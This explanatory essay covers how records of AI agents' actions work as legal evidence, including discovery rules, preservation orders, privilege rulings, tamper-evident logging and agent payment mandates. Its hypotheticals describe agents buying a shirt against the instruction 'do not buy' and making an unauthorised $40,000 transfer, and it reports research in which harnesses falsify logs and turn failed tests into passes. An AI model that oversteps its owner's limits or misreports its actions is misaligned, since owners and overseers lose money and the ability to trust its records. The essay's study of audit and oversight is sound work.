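### A shop or bank with a complaint

The shop that sold the unwanted shirt has no contract with the operator and no right to its log. It can ask the operator in writing to keep the evidence, but the request isn't binding. ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit vacates Amazon injunction; AI agent logs emerge as eDiscovery issue* explains that compelling an outsider to preserve records generally requires a subpoena or court order in a pending case. So the shop has to sue somebody first, and after the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's assistant, the user is the obvious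 defendant. Few shops would do that over a shirt, though a bank disputing a $40,000 transfer might well.

Once there is a federal lawsuit, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires each party to produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control". Courts disagree about what control means. ComplexDiscovery describes three tests identified by the Sedona Conference, a legal research group. Suppose a shopper can export the chat but can't open the operator's internal log:

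| Test for control | What the shopper would have to do |
|---|---|
| A legal right to get the record on demand | Export the chat and hand it over |
| A legal right, plus a duty to notify the other side | Hand over the chat and tell the shop that the operator has a log |
| A practical ability to get the record | Hand over the chat and perhaps ask the operator for the log |

The Sedona Conference prefers the first test and thinks the Ninth Circuit uses it, but warns that courts are inconsistent even within one circuit. A brokerage with a contractual right to the full log would control it under any of the tests. A brokerage that negotiates good access to an agent's records will therefore have more to hand over when a client sues.

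If the shopper doesn't control the log, the shop can subpoena the operator under Rule 45. The operator can object that the request is too broad or too expensive. Amazon doesn't need a subpoena in its case against Perplexity, because Perplexity is the defendant and must answer ordinary requests for documents.

### Does the Stored Communications Act protect the log?

An operator might also respond to a subpoena by citing the Stored Communications Act, which generally prohibits the providers it covers from giving the content of stored communications to private litigants. The usual solution is to get the account holder's consent, which the shop can't give for the shopper. Some courts have ordered a party to consent.

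The prohibition covers only content. "Do not buy" is clearly content, while the time at which the agent called a checkout tool probably isn't. A tool call that includes the text of a private e-mail is harder to classify. According to ComplexDiscovery, logs of an agent's actions need their own analysis.

It isn't clear that the Act covers AI agents. Congress wrote it for companies that carry people's messages, or that store and process data for the public. In Snap v. Superior Court, a 2024 murder case, a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they could access and use customers' information for their own business purposes. EFF, a digital-rights group, has urged the California Supreme Court to overrule that decision, arguing that people can reasonably expect privacy even when a provider can access their messages.

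If the appeals court was right, an operator that trains its models on customers' chats probably can't rely on the Act. An operator that trains on consumers' chats but promises business customers not to use their data might have to refuse a subpoena for a firm's log and obey one for a consumer's. Consumers would then have less protection than firms, even though consumers are much less able to negotiate.

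A federal judge in California considered the Act in December 2026, in lawsuits against OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims, their families and the provincial government brought the cases, and OpenAI asked the court to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed. The judge refused, finding that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act "applies to ChatGPT", according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

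This is weaker than a ruling that the Act doesn't apply. The dispute was about whether the public could see the logs, and many of the messages had already appeared in the press. Faisal (2026) reports in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* that the judge also allowed some redactions, including of operational guidance on weapons and explosives. Still, an operator that cites the Act against a subpoena should now expect to explain why it applies.

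### When the log is gone

Courts resolve doubts against trustees who keep poor books, but federal courts are more forgiving of ordinary litigants who lose electronic records. Rule 37(e) applies only if a party lost a record that it should have kept for a current or expected lawsuit, the loss happened because the party didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the record can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to repair that harm. It can tell a jury to assume the record was unfavourable, or decide the case on that basis, only if the party intended to keep the evidence from its opponent. This rule didn't bind the Florida state judge in Coleman v. Morgan Stanley.

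For the chat about the shirt, the results would be roughly these:

| What happened | What a federal court could do |
|---|---|
| The shopper deleted the chat before anyone expected a lawsuit | Nothing under Rule 37(e) |
| After receiving a letter from the shop's lawyer, the shopper carelessly deleted the chat and harmed the shop's case | Repair the harm, for example by letting the shop present evidence about the loss |
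| The shopper deleted the chat to stop the shop from using it | Assume it was unfavourable, or decide the case against the shopper |
| An operator outside the lawsuit deleted its log on schedule | Normally nothing to the operator |

An operator with a 30-day retention period is therefore quite safe, because it will often have deleted the log before it has reason to expect a claim. Someone who suspects the operator of deleting logs to destroy evidence could ask for its retention policy and past versions of it, as a model essay in ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* recommends. If the operator cut the period from a year to 30 days just after a serious complaint, a court might infer that intent.

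### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

Courts can also order a company to stop deleting records. The New York Times and other news publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. OpenAI was deleting some of these logs at users' request and others under its own retention policy. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep all the logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI replied that users had asked for deletion and that many privacy laws gave them that right.

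By May 2025, OpenAI hadn't told the court whether it would voluntarily set aside its output logs. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it. If a user deleted a chat about a medical problem the day after the order, the chat would have disappeared from their account, but OpenAI would have kept a copy for a lawsuit about newspaper articles.

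Days later, the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. The district judge upheld it in June. In October the two sides agreed to end the duty to save new logs as of September 26, about four and a half months after it began. The terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to almost 90 domains that the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

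OpenAI objected in an October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the newspaper still wanted it to keep user data from April to September. In November the court ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of logs with identifying details removed, and in January 2026 the court rejected the company's objections.

The order shows that a court can override both an operator's deletion policy and its users' wishes. But OpenAI was the defendant, so the case doesn't help a shop that needs a log from an operator it isn't suing. The order also did little for users, since a shopper who had deleted the words "do not buy" probably had no practical way to recover them from the separate storage.

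### Are exchanges with an AI system privileged?

People who discuss a legal dispute with an AI system may want to withhold the records. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The separate work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. US courts reached different conclusions in 2026 about whether either protection covers exchanges with AI.

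Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors, used Claude to write reports on his possible defence after he learned he was the target of a criminal investigation. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. Judge Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer, the privacy policy gave Heppner no reason to expect confidentiality, and he wasn't seeking legal advice from Claude at his lawyers' direction. The documents weren't work product either, because his lawyers hadn't asked for them and they didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy. Rakoff added that the result might have been different if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude.

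Several civil courts have been more protective. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counts at least eight opinions on AI and confidentiality in about four months. In Warner v. Gilbarco, the court reasoned that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", so using one doesn't disclose anything to an opponent. In Assini v. Hayward, the court cancelled a subpoena to OpenAI for the ChatGPT account of a defendant who had no lawyer. A Texas business court also protected litigants' ChatGPT conversations in a June ruling, which *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) treats as a break with Heppner.

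Differences in the facts explain much of the disagreement. Heppner had lawyers but acted without them, while most of the people who won in the civil cases were representing themselves. Baker Donelson thinks this difference matters more than whether a case is civil or criminal. All eight opinions came from trial-level judges, so none binds other courts.

Courts that protected these records still required some disclosure. One made a litigant name the AI service that had received confidential information, and another required a list of every document from the case that a party had shared with ChatGPT. Expert witnesses get less protection, because the other side may examine their methods. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a district judge has held that the prompts an expert's team used to choose documents for her were part of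 the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts.

The shopper's original instruction isn't privileged under any of these rulings, because its purpose was to find a shirt. If the shopper later asked the same agent how to answer the shop's lawyer, that exchange might well be work product, and someone would have to separate it from the instruction, perhaps within a single chat. A party that withholds a document must also describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim. A firm that has kept no record of what its agent did, or for whom, will struggle to do that, so a firm that deletes its records can lose a privilege as well as evidence.

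### Disclosure under Europe's new product liability rules

EU Directive 2024/2853 gives some injured people a better route to evidence than Rule 37(e) does. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim for compensation plausible. A court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

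If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The claimant doesn't have to show that the defendant meant to hide anything. The claimant must still prove the damage and that the defect caused it, though a further presumption can help when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. Someone could claim if an agent wiped their family photos, but probably not if it bought a shirt or ended an office lease, because that loss is purely financial. It is also unclear how the presumption applies to an operator that deleted its log on schedule, since the log is no longer at its disposal. A claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the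 defect and who is responsible, but the AI Act lets many companies delete logs from high-risk systems after six months.

### Keeping the log or deleting it

A full log would settle the argument about the shirt in minutes, and nobody can know in advance which task will cause trouble. But it might also contain screenshots of a medical test, e-mails from friends who never agreed to use the agent, and a year of purchases. Thieves can steal the log, an employer that pays for the account may be able to read it, and a spouse could demand it in a divorce. Heppner lost control of his documents even though they were in his own home.

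Keeping records can also weaken users' legal claim to privacy in them. In the January ruling on OpenAI's logs, the court found that users had no "substantial privacy interests" in conversations they had voluntarily shared and that the company kept in the normal course of business. If other courts agree, deletion may be the only dependable way to protect privacy. Some courts disagree, including a Colorado federal court, which said in Morgan v. V2X that sending information through an outside system "does not eliminate all expectations of privacy".

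Owners and operators can also face contradictory duties. In March 2026, the lower court in Amazon's case ordered Perplexity to destroy all the Amazon data its assistant had collected, some of which might have shown what the assistant did. The appeals court later lifted that order. In Airbnb v. Tillman, a Kansas magistrate judge found that a defendant without a lawyer had broken a confidentiality order by giving OpenAI's Codex agent access to a folder of Airbnb's files (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). The files had stayed on his own drive, but the order required him to certify safeguards, including deletion, before giving the agent access. He might have needed both a log showing what the agent had read and an operator willing to delete what it had received.

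One compromise is to delete content quickly and keep a short list of actions for longer, with the time, shop and amount of each purchase. The list costs little to store and exposes much less than the screenshots would, though payments to a clinic or a divorce lawyer can be revealing on their own. It also omits the most important fact about the shirt, the instruction "do not buy", because instructions count as content. The operator should therefore keep the owner's limits for that task with the list for at least as long as the owner or the shop can dispute the charge. It could delete the screenshots and the rest of the conversation much sooner.

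Operators could combine this with a freeze, modelled on the Canadian preservation demand. When an owner or a shop disputed a transaction, the operator would keep the full record of that task, but nobody could read it without the owner's consent or a court order, so a false complaint would do little harm. The freeze would have to override any later deletion request, including one under the AI AGENT Act's exception for records the user wants erased, and end after a fixed period if nobody sued.

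The operator could instead give the owner the full records and keep no copy. This reduces the danger from a breach at the operator and suits a firm with its own archive. But a consumer may lose the records, or delete them when they become inconvenient, and the shop would then have no other source for them.

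## How can an owner or a court trust a log that the operator wrote?

A log doesn't settle a dispute if the other side has good reason to doubt it. The operator may be the defendant, and it usually wrote the log, stored it and decided which parts to hand over. The agent may also be able to edit the log, which would make it poor evidence of what the agent did. For example, a coding agent on a laptop can often change any file its owner can, including a plain-text transcript of its work.

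Cryptography can show that nobody has changed a log since a particular time, but not that the log was true or complete when the operator wrote it. To check that, someone has to compare the log with a record that neither the operator nor its agent wrote.

### How to detect changes to a log

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each log entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. The log of the shirt purchase might look like this, with invented four-character hashes (real ones often have 64 characters):

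| Entry | Content | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00 Owner: find a shirt under $30, do not buy | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:01 Agent opens the shop's page | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 14:02 Agent orders a shirt for $28 | a94b | 03d7 |

Suppose someone deletes the words "do not buy" from entry 1, which changes its hash from 7c1e to e520. If the log stored a separate hash beside each entry, the culprit could replace 7c1e with e520 and nobody would notice. In a chain, entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so the two entries no longer match. To hide the change, the culprit would have to recalculate entry 2 and then entry 3, which a computer can do almost instantly.

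A digital signature prevents outsiders from passing off a rewritten log as the original. The operator signs each hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder, or an agent without access to the secret key, can recalculate the hashes but can't sign them. The operator has the key, though, so it can still rewrite the whole log and sign it again.

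Someone outside the company needs a copy of the newest hash, 03d7, to guard against tampering by the operator. The outsider could be a public time-stamping service, which doesn't need access to the log. If the operator later rewrites entry 1, the chain will end in a different hash from the one the outsider has. The operator must send the hash promptly, because until then it can change the entries without detection. If it sends one hash a day, it has up to a day to remove an embarrassing entry.

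In the next table, each column adds a protection to the ones before it:

| Alteration | Separate hashes | Chain | Signatures | Outsider's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits entry 1 and leaves the hashes alone | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edits entry 1 and recalculates only its hash | Missed | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| An intruder edits entry 1 and recalculates every hash | Missed | Missed | Detected | Detected |
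| An intruder deletes entry 3 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| The operator edits entry 1, recalculates every hash and signs again | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| The operator never logs the order | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The operator logs a false instruction from the start and signs it | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last two rows matter most when the operator is the defendant. If its software had misrecorded the instruction as "buy a shirt under $30", every hash and signature would still be correct. The storage formats for broker-dealers also can't reveal that an entry was wrong when it was recorded.

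### Logs that pass the checks and are still wrong

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents. In all of them, only the harness (the software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls) wrote the log. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

The researchers then made one coding agent's harness falsify its own log in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The log's hash chain passed verification every time.

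Logs can also be incomplete without any sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model asked for several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This and a similar fault left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model. Across five agents, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those were SWE-agent's.

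A court's expert may not notice if something is missing from a log. Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each and showed the altered and original versions, separately, to AI models and people. One of the better models flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Groups of three human volunteers, voting by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. Forensic examiners might do better than these volunteers, but a careful alteration leaves little evidence for them to find.

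Comparing the log with a second record worked far better. A separate program relayed all messages between the harness and the model and kept its own copy. It also recorded each process the agent started and each file the agent changed. In a test with comparison rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

Another experiment showed that the record of processes was also necessary. The harness changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the log, so the copied messages were false too. But the separate program had recorded how each test actually ended, and its record revealed the false results in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

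A dishonest operator could falsify the separate program's record as well. If another company supplies the model, that company's own copy of what passed through the model is better evidence. The researchers retrieved the supplier's copies of 708 calls to the model, and all of them matched the separate program's record exactly. But the supplier may delete its copies after 30 days, as Anthropic normally does, and an operator that runs its own model has no separate supplier. The tests covered only coding tasks of at most seven minutes. For a shopping agent, the most useful records to compare with the operator's log are probably the shop's record of the order and the bank's record of the charge.

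### Can records prove that an agent behaved properly?

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, sets out what anyone would need to check a claim such as "a person approves every external email". The claim must specify the exact policy, the actions and dates it covers, which records would settle it, who writes those records, and how they lead to a verdict. The records may support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecided. A claim such as "our agent is safe" is too vague to check against any log.

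Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent e-mails documents. A person must approve every external e-mail with an attachment before it is sent, and the approval server records the recipient and the attachment's hash. A mail gateway separately records each delivery. When the agent's log matches the server's and the gateway's records of an e-mail, the firm can show that it followed the policy.

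In another case, the agent's log records a click by the user confirming the e-mail in the chat window, but the server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, this single e-mail disproves the firm's claim. The recorded click isn't enough, because it comes from the agent's own software. Likewise, if a hosted shopping agent asks for confirmation in its chat before paying, and only the operator has a record of the answer, a court has only the operator's word that the owner agreed.

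If the firm has lost the server's log for the hour when an e-mail went out, nobody can say whether a person approved it. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate fault, but wouldn't treat it as proof that the agent broke the policy. A court applying trust law would be harsher and resolve the doubt against the trustee who lost the books.

Zhao also proves that some claims are impossible to support from the wrong records. Suppose an operator claims that its agent made no unapproved purchases in March, and its log lists two purchases, both approved. If the agent had made a third purchase without approval and the operator had left it out, the log would be identical, with equally valid hashes and signatures. Anyone who reads only the log must therefore reach the same verdict whether or not there was a third purchase. Both "supported" and "contradicted" could be wrong, so the only safe verdict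 is that the log can't settle the claim.

To support a claim about everything an agent did, the evidence therefore has to meet three conditions:

- **Coverage:** it must rule out an unlogged violation, for example through a gateway that every e-mail must pass.
- **Authorisation:** an independent record must show that a person approved the action, including details that matter, such as the recipient or the price.
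- **Completeness:** someone must check separately that nothing is missing, because an intact log can still be incomplete.

A claim that an agent always asks for approval before buying is much easier to disprove than to prove. One reliably recorded purchase disproves it if a complete and independent record of approvals shows no approval for that purchase. This helps an owner with a complaint, who usually needs to prove only one bad purchase. An operator that advertises that its agent always asks first has the harder task of proving the claim.

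The proofs assume that the operator may omit actions but never invents them. Dai and colleagues' experiment shows that software can do both, but allowing for invented actions only makes it harder to support a claim from the operator's log. Independence is a more serious practical problem. In Zhao's example, other teams at the same firm run the server and the gateway. That may be fine for an internal audit, but an opponent in a lawsuit could reasonably object that the firm controls all three records. Zhao also hasn't tested the method on a real agent, and meeting the three conditions doesn't guarantee that the evidence is sufficient.

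### A log on the owner's own computer

When the owner runs the agent on a laptop, the shop has to decide whether to trust the owner's log. Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what an AI agent does on their own hardware. Zhang's program, PunkGo, sits between the agent and the log. It checks whether the agent has permission for an action, can pause the action until a person approves it, and then records it.

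PunkGo uses a Merkle tree instead of a simple chain. With four entries, the computer hashes each one, combines the hashes in pairs, and combines the two results into a top hash. To prove that entry 1 is in the log, the owner shows the shop entry 1, the hash of entry 2 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The shop can recalculate the top hash from these without reading the other entries. With 10,000 entries, the proof needs only 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. In the shirt dispute, the owner could prove what the log contained about one purchase without revealing a medical appointment from the same afternoon.

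In Zhang's tests on a fast desktop computer, PunkGo typically took between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds to record an action and could record about 400 actions a second. This would hardly slow down an agent that waits several seconds for each reply from a model. Producing a proof from a log of 10,000 entries took about 19 milliseconds, but the program became too slow to test with 100,000 entries. Zhang estimates that a personal agent takes hundreds to a few thousand actions a day, so a busy agent's log could reach that size within months. PunkGo therefore needs a better method before long-term use.

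Speed is probably the easiest of PunkGo's problems to fix. PunkGo doesn't carry out the agent's actions itself, so it records what the agent reports, which may be false. By default, it also doesn't log actions that it blocks for lack of permission. An owner might well want to know, for example, that the agent tried to buy something 12 times before it found an account that worked.

PunkGo's main limitation is that someone with full control of the computer can stop it, change the stored entries and rebuild the tree. On a laptop, that person is usually the owner, whom the shop has most reason to doubt. Zhang suggests regularly publishing the tree's top hash or sending it to a trusted third party. PunkGo can export the hash in a suitable format but doesn't yet publish it or send it to anyone. Until it does, its log is useful for catching a misbehaving agent but much less useful for convincing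 a shop.

### Signed limits that reach the shop

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, creates evidence of the owner's permission before a purchase and sends it to the other companies involved. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an owner who tells an agent to buy shoes when the price falls below $100.

First, the agent turns the request into precise limits. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen controlled by ordinary software and not by a language model, then shows these limits to the owner for approval. This produces two signed documents called mandates. The checkout mandate is for the shop and covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate is for the companies that handle the payment and covers terms such as the budget and the card. Both identify the agent's signing key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire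 as soon as the task allows.

When the agent finds the shoes for $90, the shop signs a description of the order. The agent then signs a second pair of mandates, which are specific to that purchase and contain the hash of the shop's description. The shop checks the order against the owner's limits before completing it. The company that supplies the card details, and the card network if one is involved, check the payment against the spending limits. Signed receipts record whether each side accepted. The process is simpler if the owner is present, because they can approve the final order directly.

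A shop that followed these rules would have refused the order for the shirt, because the owner had never approved a purchase. AP2 comes close to meeting Zhao's condition on authorisation, because the shop gets its own copy of the approval and its details. But AP2 works only if the shop asks for a mandate. An agent that signs in through a browser with the owner's password can still buy the shirt without a mandate if the shop doesn't ask for one.

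AP2 also doesn't guarantee that the evidence is independent of the operator. The operator may provide the trusted surface inside its own app, and AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, allows the signature to come from either the owner's credential or an agent company on an approved list. If the operator both shows the limits and signs for them, the shop receives the operator's account of what the owner wanted. The signature would expose any later change to that account, but not whether it was false from the start. For larger purchases, a signature made with a key on the owner's phone would be much better evidence.

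The AP2 specification leaves to others such matters as how companies resolve disputes, how long they keep mandates and receipts, and how anyone retrieves them later. A shop could therefore follow AP2 and delete the checkout mandate before the owner notices the charge. The specification suggests an automatic way to request that mandate, using the payment's transaction number, would be valuable, but doesn't provide one. It also doesn't cover one shopping agent passing its authority to another.

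AP2 doesn't decide who bears the loss either. Its stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks set their own liability rules. A bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper allowed. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that banks were still debating liability in November, when speakers at a payments conference discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated.

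Card companies are working to close that gap. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a way for the companies in a card payment to look up what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets standards for secure sign-in, announced in April that it would base specifications for agent payments on AP2 and a similar Mastercard system, Verifiable Intent. Without a shared standard, shops might have to check a different kind of permission for every agent.

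### One reference number for each task

AP2 links the records of a payment, but an agent may contact several companies before it buys anything, or never buy anything. Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that would be included in every request the agent makes. Each company would store the number with its own record. Engineers already use similar numbers to follow one operation through several computer systems.

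The operator would attach the number to a signed statement of the owner's limits, because the number alone wouldn't give the agent permission to do anything. The owner would approve the statement before the agent started. For the shirt, the limits might be to search for no more than 15 minutes, buy nothing, and not authorize another agent to buy. The operator would also keep the original request, so that an investigator could check whether the operator had translated it into limits correctly. If the agent tried to buy the shirt, the shop would compare the order with the limits, refuse it, and record the refusal under the same number. The owner would get a short receipt showing that the agent had tried to buy the shirt and that the shop had stopped it.

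The shared number would also help where no money moves. If an agent sent the letter that ended an office lease, the e-mail company's record and the operator's log would have the same number, so an investigator wouldn't have to match them by time and address. But the operator issues the number and could omit it from an embarrassing request. The system therefore works best if shops and e-mail companies reject agents' requests that have no number, but few will do so until most agents use one.

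Luitel wants the numbers to be random, short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task, because a permanent number would let companies track the owner. But investigators need a stable way to identify the agent. Luitel's doctoral research followed organisations through years of data-breach records, and when an organisation's identifier changed, its history was split up. An agent with a new identifier for every task would be just as hard to follow, and its owner might never discover that it had made the same mistake at five shops.

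A sensible compromise would be to give the agent a lasting identifier, which the operator keeps and reveals in a dispute, and a temporary number for each task, which the shops see. The technology for lasting identifiers already exists. For instance, *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes decentralised identifiers, which would let an agent prove its identity without relying on a single company's register.

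### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project to show how organisations can apply existing security standards to agents. The project would cover how to identify an agent, limit its access, link it to a particular user, log its actions, and trace the prompts and data behind them. NIST asks the public how agents could keep tamper-proof, verifiable logs and connect each action to a person's approval, and whether an agent's identifying details should be permanent or last for only one task.

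The first phase covers agents inside organisations, where both the agents and the systems they use are easier to see and control. It excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, though later phases could cover agents that individuals use. A company can give its own agent an identity, limit its permissions and make its systems keep compatible logs, but a shop can't do any of this for a stranger's agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) likewise find that once agents cross company boundaries, a company can't apply many of the necessary controls on its own.

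Starting inside organisations is reasonable for an engineering project, and it should help a brokerage whose agents work on its own systems. But it postpones the shopper's problem, which is that the operator, the shop and the payment service each have their own identifiers and record-keeping rules.

NIST has not yet published a standard, but its later blog post *Back to the Future*, which draws on the public comments, recommends that every agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. It warns that people who give agents their passwords make it hard to prove later who did what. The post accepts that consumer agents are more difficult, because a company has little control over their identities and may be unable to tell an agent from a person. It also warns against asking for approval too often, since people start clicking "allow" without reading.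 A log of such clicks would be weak evidence in court of what the owner wanted.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a talk scheduled for November 10, counts more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper and still describes the demonstration project as planned. NCCoE's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) If Congress passed the AI AGENT Act as drafted, it would give NIST a deadline for the work on consumer agents that NIST has so far postponed.

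## Which party should bear the duty in which arrangement?

Suppose a hosted agent transfers $40,000 from its owner's savings to a stranger's account at 3:20 on a Tuesday afternoon. The owner says she never asked for the transfer. The operator can't show otherwise, because a storage fault has erased everything it recorded between 3:00 and 4:00, including the chat. The bank has a record of a valid login, the amount and the recipient, so only her permission is in doubt. The result depends heavily on which rules apply:

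| Rules | Who has to prove what | Likely result for the operator | Does the owner get the $40,000 back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust accounting | The operator must prove that she authorised the transfer | It repays the money if it can't | Yes |
| Agency law | The operator, if it held her money; otherwise probably the owner | It may have excluded the duty to account in its terms | Perhaps |
| Broker-dealer rules, if the operator were a brokerage | The regulator must show that a required record is missing | A fine | Not by this route |
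| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | The FTC must usually show a pattern of violations | A possible fine or removal from the register | No, because she can't sue under the Act |
| EU AI Act | Nobody, because this isn't a high-risk use | Nothing | No |
| Ordinary contract and tort | The owner must prove that the agent had no permission | It pays only if she succeeds | Perhaps, if the court believes her |

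Trust accounting is the best of these for the owner. The bank's record establishes the amount, so the operator must repay $40,000 unless it finds other proof, such as an e-mail in which she told the recipient to expect the money. But she must first convince the court that the operator was a fiduciary. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) describes a precedent that might help her. ERISA, the US law on workplace benefit plans, makes a plan's service provider a fiduciary to the extent that it has discretionary authority or control over the plan's assets. If courts applied a similar test to AI agents, an operator whose agent could decide to move someone's savings would be a fiduciary for that task, even if nobody had set up a trust.

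A fine wouldn't help her. FINRA's two customer funds show that a regulator can do more than impose fines, but their standard payments of a few thousand dollars would cover little of her loss. Under the AI AGENT Act, the FTC would have a better case here than over a single missing entry, because the storage fault probably erased other customers' records too.

In an ordinary lawsuit, her main evidence would be her own testimony, because a federal court couldn't assume that records lost by accident were bad for the operator.

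Once the log is gone, none of these rules can establish whether an owner authorised a transfer. Suppose 100 owners bring identical $40,000 claims over transfers they say they didn't authorise, but 30 of them did. If the operator must pay everyone, it pays $4 million, of which $1.2 million goes to the 30 who authorised their transfers. If the courts reject every claim, the other 70 owners lose $2.8 million. If 70 had authorised their transfers instead of 30, making the operator pay would be the less accurate rule. The better reason to make the operator pay is that only it could have prevented the loss of the log.

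Such a rule would tempt some owners to lie once they learned a log was missing. An operator could reduce this risk by asking owners for a signed account of the instructions before it reveals what records it has.

### A brokerage's client and an owner with a laptop

Suppose a brokerage uses the hosted agent, and the agent sends $40,000 of a client's money to a stranger. The client has never dealt with the operator, so she claims against the brokerage. If the brokerage managed the account as a fiduciary, it would have to prove that she gave permission, but the operator has lost the records it would need. The SEC could also fine the brokerage for losing any records it was required to keep, as it fined J.P. Morgan Securities after its archive vendor's mistake. The AI AGENT Act would probably treat the brokerage as the user, which would leave the client with no right to the log. In an ordinary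 lawsuit, she would again have to prove her case.

The brokerage could then try to recover its $40,000 loss from the operator. If the contract capped the operator's liability at one year's fees, or $12,000, the brokerage would bear the other $28,000.

An owner who runs the agent on her own laptop has no operator to blame for a missing log. Nobody else agreed to manage the money, so nobody owes her an accounting. The SEC's rules don't apply to her, and the AI AGENT Act would make her both the provider and the user. If she asked the bank to return the $40,000, she would have little evidence except her own word. Her position would be worse if the money belonged to someone else. A daughter who let the agent pay her father's bills, for example, would have to account to him, and the missing log would count against her.

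### Why the operator should keep the log

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) suggests dividing liability for harm according to who could have prevented it and who has the resources to remedy it. Courts could consider each party's access to information about the agent, its power to change the agent's design or operation, and its technical and financial means. Kolt proposes this test for harm in general, but it works even better for missing records. The owner could have prevented the transfer by keeping the agent away from her savings, but she could have done nothing about a fault in the operator's storage.

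Kolt notes that developers can also build an AI agent's system to record its actions automatically. The operator can then build the logging once and use it for every customer. If customers each had to keep their own log, they would all repeat the same work, and most would probably forget to do it.

Gabison and Xian argue similarly, on economic grounds, that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. Users often can't tell whether an agent has a defect, and couldn't repair it if they knew. Companies that supply agents may resist liability because they can't predict how customers will use the product and don't want a risk they can't measure. But an operator can measure how often it loses records. Suppose it moves $1 billion a year for its customers and loses the records for $100,000 of that, or 0.01%. If owners disputed 1% of the unrecorded amount, the operator would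 pay $1,000.

The duty to keep records should apply to any company that runs an agent for someone else, however closely it supervises the agent. Kolt warns that agency law can reward neglect, because people who exercise less control over an agent are less likely to be liable for its wrongs. If a court also tied record-keeping duties to control, an operator could reduce its duties by supervising its agents less.

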